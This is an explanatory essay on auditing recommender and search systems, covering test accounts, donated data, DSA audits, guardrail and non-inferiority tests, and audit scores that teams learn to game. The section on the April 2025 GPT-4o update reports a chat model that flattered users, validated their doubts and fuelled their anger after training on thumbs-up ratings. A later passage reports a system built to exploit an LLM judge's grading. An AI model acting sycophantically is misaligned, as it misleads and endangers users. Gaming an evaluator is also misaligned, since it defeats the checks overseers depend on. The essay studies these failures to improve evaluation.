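A stronger design gives the accounts real people's histories. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), groups of four bots first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat the bots alike. After 30 or 120 videos, one bot continued along the user's actual path, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always choosing the top recommendation in the sidebar.

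The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up, on average, with less partisan viewing than the real users, and the difference was larger for people who watched a lot of partisan content. This is good evidence that those users' own choices mattered more than the recommendations during the period the bots replayed, because recommendations that pushed people towards partisan videos should have left the bots with more partisan viewing than the users. It doesn't rule out an earlier influence, because the recommendations had helped shape the histories that the bots copied.

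### Whether test accounts resemble anyone

Researchers disagree about what ordinary test accounts can show. Recommenders learn from behaviour, so critics argue that an account with artificial behaviour can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of users' preferences. Defenders reply that artificial behaviour is the advantage of test accounts, since the auditor can hold it fixed and see what the system does by itself. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes both positions.

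An auditor might set up a test account that claims to belong to a 13-year-old and watches every dieting video to the end. If a third of its feed is about dieting after an hour, the auditor has learned how the system responds to that behavior, but not how many 13-year-olds behave that way. If most of them skip four dieting videos out of five, their feeds may look quite different.

Showing that a system will produce a high-impact failure may be enough to justify a fix, though. Test accounts also allow experiments that would be wrong to run on people, such as having a child linger on self-harm videos to see what the feed does next. The critics' objection is much stronger when auditors use a few accounts to estimate how common a harm is or to blame the algorithm for what people watch.

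The platform may also treat a test account differently from a person. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier studies of what personalises the For You feed. The attempt took about nine person-months, and the results had changed considerably in three years. Data the researchers obtained under European privacy law also suggested that TikTok may have ignored some of the test accounts' deliberate actions. If the platform ignores a test account's likes, an auditor could wrongly conclude that likes have no effect.

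Newer audits try to make the accounts more lifelike. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses a language model to operate accounts whose personas come from survey data. The researchers argue that comparing runs of the same persona cancels out the model's biases. That works only if the biases affect both runs equally. A model biased toward angry posts, for instance, might react more strongly in the run that contains more of them.

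Even lifelike test accounts can't show whether a result is good enough for the people concerned. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's "Not Interested" button, notes this limit in its own method. A test account can show that pressing the button changes the feed, but users may have expected a much bigger change.

### Data donated by users

Auditors can learn what real people see by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feed, or to request their own data from the platform and pass it on. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study of 347 TikTok users that used donated data to measure how often they pressed "like" and how much of each video they watched. Test accounts can't supply this information, but auditors need it to make those accounts behave realistically.

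Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the feeds from the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues. They treated each person's chronological feed as an estimate of what that person would have seen without engagement ranking. They matched 188 people on the right with 188 similar people on the left because 77% of the participants leaned left.

Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the engagement-ranked ones. Right-leaning accounts also gained more visibility from engagement ranking than left-leaning ones. But this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account, and its verification status.

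The result suggests that the ranking rewarded certain behaviour and connections rather than political views themselves. It is a correlation, so it can't show that an account would have gained visibility by posting angrier messages. The feeds also came only from people who agreed to share them. People with embarrassing or illegal viewing habits are less likely to volunteer, and their feeds may contain the worst failures.

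### Panel surveys

Surveys can reach people who would never donate their data, and an outside organisation can ask the same questions about several companies at once. They can show how many people rely on a system and how much they trust it. In a BBC survey published alongside the EBU audit, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. The Reuters Institute's yearly survey found that the share of respondents using AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026.

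High trust makes errors more dangerous, because people who trust a summary have less reason to check it. But the surveys can't show how many of these people received a wrong answer. Outside surveys also lack a holdout group like the one in Instagram's 2021 survey.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some auditors much better access. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year, at their own expense, to check whether they have met their duties under the act. If the result isn't fully positive, the company has to carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it hasn't.

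Several of these duties concern ranked systems. Companies must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They must also assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including their recommenders. But the act doesn't require the auditor to sample and grade recommendations, so a DSA audit isn't necessarily a quality audit.

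*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed managers, watched procedures and sometimes repeated them. These methods work well for an accounting control, which will probably do the same thing tomorrow as today, but a recommender's output changes with its users, content and training data. An auditor might also confirm that TikTok explains its recommendations without discovering that a third of the explanations given to some accounts were false.

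The published reports are therefore more informative about procedures than about what people see. In the first round, in late 2024, 19 companies published audits, and every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact (2026). A single failed duty is enough for a report to contain a negative conclusion. Companies published most of the second round in November and December 2025. KPMG, an accounting firm that does such audits, found that the rules on content moderation received the most negative opinions, especially those on handling complaints. The European Commission's requests for information focused mainly on risk assessment, then on recommenders. On the same timetable, the third round should appear in late 2026.

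The first round's findings on recommenders are hard to compare across companies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, found that companies and auditors had developed their own definitions and methods, which made reading the reports together like "comparing apples to artichokes". DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the auditors' reluctance to interpret the law or properly assess risks, particularly those from recommenders. Some variation is reasonable, since a shopping site and a video feed pose different risks, but without a shared measure nobody can tell whether one feed is safer than another or has improved since last year.

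The companies also choose and pay their auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, and some of its unfavourable findings concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Other auditors can see that they may lose a client if they write a critical report, though the change doesn't prove that BDO was more lenient. Google, by contrast, kept its auditor, EY, for the second round. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating auditors or paying them from public funds as ways to reduce the pressure to be lenient.

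They mainly propose adding test accounts to these audits, for example to check whether platforms show minors advertising based on profiling. This would test what the system does instead of what the platform promises in its documents. Test accounts may not behave like real users, but an auditor with legal access is unusually well placed to deal with that problem. The auditor could compare the test accounts with the platform's records of real users of the same age and see whether they watch, skip and search in similar ways.

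## What to do when engagement and the audit disagree

When an audit contradicts the engagement metrics, someone has to decide whether to ship a change, hold it back or withdraw it. The decision depends on why they differ, and every combination has more than one likely explanation:

| Engagement | Audited quality | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The change helped, or the judge shares the ranker's mistakes | Have independent people grade a sample, and count severe defects separately |
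| Up | Down | People have to search harder, the content is moreish or misleading, or the audit's standard is wrong | Separate visits from effort, and read the results that got worse |
| Down | Up | People finish sooner, or the audit rewards results they don't want | Check whether searches succeed, survey users and run the test for longer |
| Down | Down | The change did harm, or a technical fault affected both measurements | Stop the rollout and compare with the old version |

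Engagement can also stay flat while quality falls. *SAGE* (Le, Lu et al., 2026) describes an LLM judge that grades LinkedIn's search results from 0 to 4. During a production incident, the share of top-ten results graded 0 or 1 rose by 40% in a week. LinkedIn's closest engagement proxy for relevance, which compares job dismissals with job applications, barely moved. The paper charts both measures, which makes this better evidence than Target's cases, but it doesn't say what went wrong and shows only one engagement metric.

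The choice of engagement metric can change which row of the table applies. In 2018 Facebook began ranking its feed for "meaningful social interactions", a score in which a like earned 1 point and a significant comment earned 30. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that time spent fell, as Facebook had predicted, while the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. The survey results therefore agreed with time spent but not with daily users.

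Some apparent disagreements are just noise. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared offline scores for versions of an AI assistant at Meta with the results of later A/B tests. They counted a score as wrong about direction only when both confidence intervals excluded zero and the effects had opposite signs. Across 113 comparisons, a raw score produced 31 such errors, and a calibrated version of it produced none. An audit team can use the same counting rule, but it shouldn't share Meta's goal of predicting engagement. If a team adjusted a quality audit until it always agreed with A/B tests, the audit could no longer find the failures that engagement metrics miss.

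### Guardrails and non-inferiority tests

A guardrail is a metric that a change must not worsen by more than a set amount, however much it improves other metrics. The simplest rule is to ship a change unless the test shows significant harm, but a harmful change can easily pass when the sample is small, because small samples seldom provide enough data to detect harm. A non-inferiority test is stricter. The team sets a margin beforehand, and the change passes only if the whole plausible range for the increase in harm, usually a 95% confidence interval, is below that margin.

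Suppose raters grade 5,000 results from each version of a search engine and find 20 severe defects in the old version and 35 in the new one. The defect rate has risen from 0.4% to 0.7%, or by 0.3 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.004 × 0.996 ÷ 5,000 + 0.007 × 0.993 ÷ 5,000) = 0.00148, or 0.148 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.29 points, so the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.59. If the team had set a margin of 0.1 points, the change would fail even if clicks rose. Other outcomes show how the two rules differ:

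| Severe defects, old and new | Results graded per version | 95% interval for the rise, in points | Significant harm? | Within the 0.1 margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 35 | 5,000 | 0.01 to 0.59 | Yes | No |
| 20 and 30 | 5,000 | −0.08 to 0.48 | No | No |
| 20 and 20 | 5,000 | −0.25 to 0.25 | No | No |
| 250 and 250 | 62,500 | −0.07 to 0.07 | No | Yes |

Even a tie fails with 5,000 ratings per version, because a sample that small can't rule out a rise of 0.25 points. If the two versions are equally good, the team needs about 62,500 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of passing. At the 10 cents that Pinterest reported for a human label, that would cost about $12,500. A team that can't afford this should admit that it hasn't tested for a rise of 0.1 points. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026), for example, reports that a change to LinkedIn's people search kept judged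 relevance on common queries within 0.4% of the old version, but it makes no claim of non-inferiority, because it has no confidence intervals for those queries.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses. A change ships only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test, no metric gets significantly worse, and the experiment passes checks for faults. The paper's example of a guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, but an audited defect rate could serve equally well.

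Adding guardrails makes it harder for good changes to pass. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing all ten. To keep an 80% chance of approving a good change, Schultzberg and colleagues' correction requires about 98% power for each test, which roughly doubles the sample. A company has good reason, then, to choose a few important guardrails.

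Setting the margin means deciding how much harm to accept. On a site that shows ten million results a day, a margin of 0.1 percentage points allows up to 10,000 more severe defects a day. That might be tolerable for misleading headlines, but a single confirmed fake bank helpline could justify holding a launch. Ten changes that each raise the defect rate by 0.05 points could also all pass and together raise it from 0.4% to 0.9%. Spotify's rule against significant deterioration would stop some of them, and comparing each release with a fixed older version would show the total increase.

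### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of a ChatGPT launch that went ahead despite testers' doubts. ChatGPT is a chat assistant, not a ranked system, so we can infer little from this case about how often search engines or feeds fail this way. But it is a useful documented example of a company overruling qualitative warnings because users seemed happy.

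According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the GPT-4o model did well in most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, which here meant flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

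The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

One likely cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also used those ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured what the training had optimised and couldn't provide an independent check.

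*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, according to four employees, users of the new version were more likely to return each day. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it, apparently before the launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the one OpenAI went back to. A comparison between two versions can't show that the older one is good enough.

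OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early-testing phase. Fortune (2026) reports that some users remained attached to GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to raise engagement. Those are allegations, and the account of the April launch doesn't show that OpenAI intended to manipulate users.

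### Who can block a launch

A guardrail has little effect if the people responsible for it can only advise. At Facebook, concerns about engagement sometimes overrode concerns about quality. In 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI [meaningful social interactions] impact".

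Later that year, another team trained a model to demote posts that users would probably call "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that the model worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable content in the feed but didn't reduce visits, and Facebook approved it. A Facebook spokesman said the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

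The fall in visits was some evidence of lower satisfaction, since sessions per user is one of the better proxies for it. But people may also visit less when a feed stops provoking them. Roose and colleagues don't report the size of either effect, so outsiders can't judge whether the compromise was reasonable.

A company could enforce its quality standards by letting someone outside the launching team block any release that fails a guardrail. A named senior manager could overrule the block, but would have to record the reason and a date for checking the outcome. Testers who feel that something is off should have less power, because a feeling can't be tested against a margin. They could delay the launch for a few days while someone turns their concern into a written standard and has judges grade both versions blind. These delays could also hold up good updates, and OpenAI doesn't say how often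 testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

### From a finding to its cause

A team should check the audit before looking for a fault in the ranker. Li and colleagues diagnose their offline score in a fixed order, starting with what it is supposed to measure, then the model that scores, then the test cases and calibration. The order matters because later steps can't repair a mistake in an earlier one. For a quality audit, the equivalent order is the standard, the judge, the sample and then the ranked system.

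LinkedIn keeps numbered versions of its grading policy because a new definition of relevance can change the score even when search hasn't changed. To see whether this has happened, a team can grade the same saved results under both versions. It can then check the judge against fixed human labels and check that the mix of queries is the same.

If the audit is sound, splitting the grade into parts helps engineers narrow down the fault. LinkedIn's judge scores attributes such as job title, seniority and location separately. If a search for "entry level data analyst" starts to return jobs for senior analysts, the title score stays high and the seniority score drops, so engineers can start with the code that handles experience. They can replay the affected queries, restoring one component at a time, until the failure disappears. Language models can suggest causes, as they do at Target and Disney,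 and engineers can test those suggestions with a replay.

Faults can also come from a combination of changes. OpenAI had tested the parts of the GPT-4o update separately, and each looked beneficial, but it initially thought that they may have caused the problem together. A team therefore needs to audit the combined release as well as its parts.

Once the team has confirmed a failure, it can turn it into a permanent test that runs before every release. For a fake bank helpline, the test might contain 50 ways of asking for the bank's number and fail if any page of results shows a number that isn't on the bank's official list. Testing only the original query would encourage a fix for that query alone. In a similar check before launch, LinkedIn replayed real queries and found that one candidate version returned 16% less of the good material in the top ten for searches about companies. LinkedIn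 stopped that version before any member saw it.

Permanent tests cover only known kinds of failure, and a team picks them because something went wrong. Their pass rate can't estimate how common defects are, so the company still needs a random sample.

### When teams are rewarded for the audit score

An audit score can lose its value once people's bonuses or launches depend on it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains one reason. Researchers validate a score on the systems that exist at the time. If developers then build new systems to raise that score, it may no longer reflect quality.

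This can happen without cheating. Suppose a team tries 20 rankers that are all equally good, and the audit has a standard error of 0.5 points. By luck alone, the highest-scoring ranker will score about 0.9 points above the average. If the team ships that ranker and reports the score it used to choose it, the team will claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

Grading the winner on a new, hidden sample would remove this illusion. Hiding the sample also stops engineers from fixing individual queries to pass the audit. But engineers need examples, so a company can divide its sample into an open part for finding faults and a sealed part for deciding launches. Any sealed query that engineers have seen moves to the open part, and a new one replaces it. The company also has to limit how often it reports the sealed score, since a team that gets a score every day can keep trying versions until one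 does well.

These precautions don't stop a ranker from exploiting patterns in the judge's grading. Clarke and Dietz describe a system that one team entered in a TREC contest to demonstrate the problem. The team pooled documents from 15 rankings, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt, and put the best-graded ones first. Although the contest used new queries and a different prompt for its automatic judge, the system came 5th on the automatic grades but only 28th on human ones. Keeping the judge's prompt secret would offer limited protection, because competitors can approximate it. Dietz and colleagues recommend using several metrics along with human labels, so that a gain on one judge's score must also appear on other measures.

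Having a separate team own the audit keeps the launching team from softening it, unless both teams report to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. Paying auditors for each defect they find would bias them toward reporting too many. Separate ownership also can't make the judge independent of the ranking model. LinkedIn trains its ranking model on grades from the same judge it uses to measure results, so a large fall in poor matches, as graded by that judge, is partly circular evidence of improvement.

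### When engagement should overrule the audit

Engagement can provide the outside check that such an audit lacks. LinkedIn used the model to filter its job alerts and measured the effect in two A/B tests. Poor matches fell by 29% and 51% according to the judge's own grades, and daily active users rose by 0.12% and 0.13%. The count of daily users doesn't rely on the judge's grades, so its rise is better evidence that the alerts improved. The evidence isn't conclusive, because LinkedIn also sent more alerts, and that alone could have brought people back.

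An audit can also give high grades to something that doesn't help anyone. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a streaming service that wrote explanations for its recommendations and had a language model check their quality. The checks couldn't show whether the explanations helped members. In a five-week A/B test, sessions in which someone found something to play rose by 0.3%. If the test had shown no benefit, the company would have had good reason to drop the explanations, however well written they were.

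Judges also make mistakes that users don't. Le and colleagues found that human reviewers had missed evidence deep inside long job advertisements and profiles. After they corrected the labels, agreement between the judge and the human labels rose from a kappa of 0.67 to 0.71. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues more generally that any judge, human or machine, will underrate a system that is better than the judge. If a ranker finds a suitable job that the judge wrongly marks as irrelevant, the ranker's score falls.

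Suppose a new ranking shows more jobs that ask for "0–2 years of experience" to people who search for entry-level work. Auditors mark these jobs down because the listings don't contain the words "entry level", but more people apply and more of them get interviews. The company should trust the engagement data in this case, because applicants can read the requirements and the interviews are evidence that employers also consider the jobs entry-level. It should correct the audit standard and have judges regrade both rankings without knowing which is which. Without the regrade, any team that fails an audit could dismiss the result by declaring the standard wrong.

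Engagement deserves much less weight when users can't see the defect, as with the fake bank helpline.
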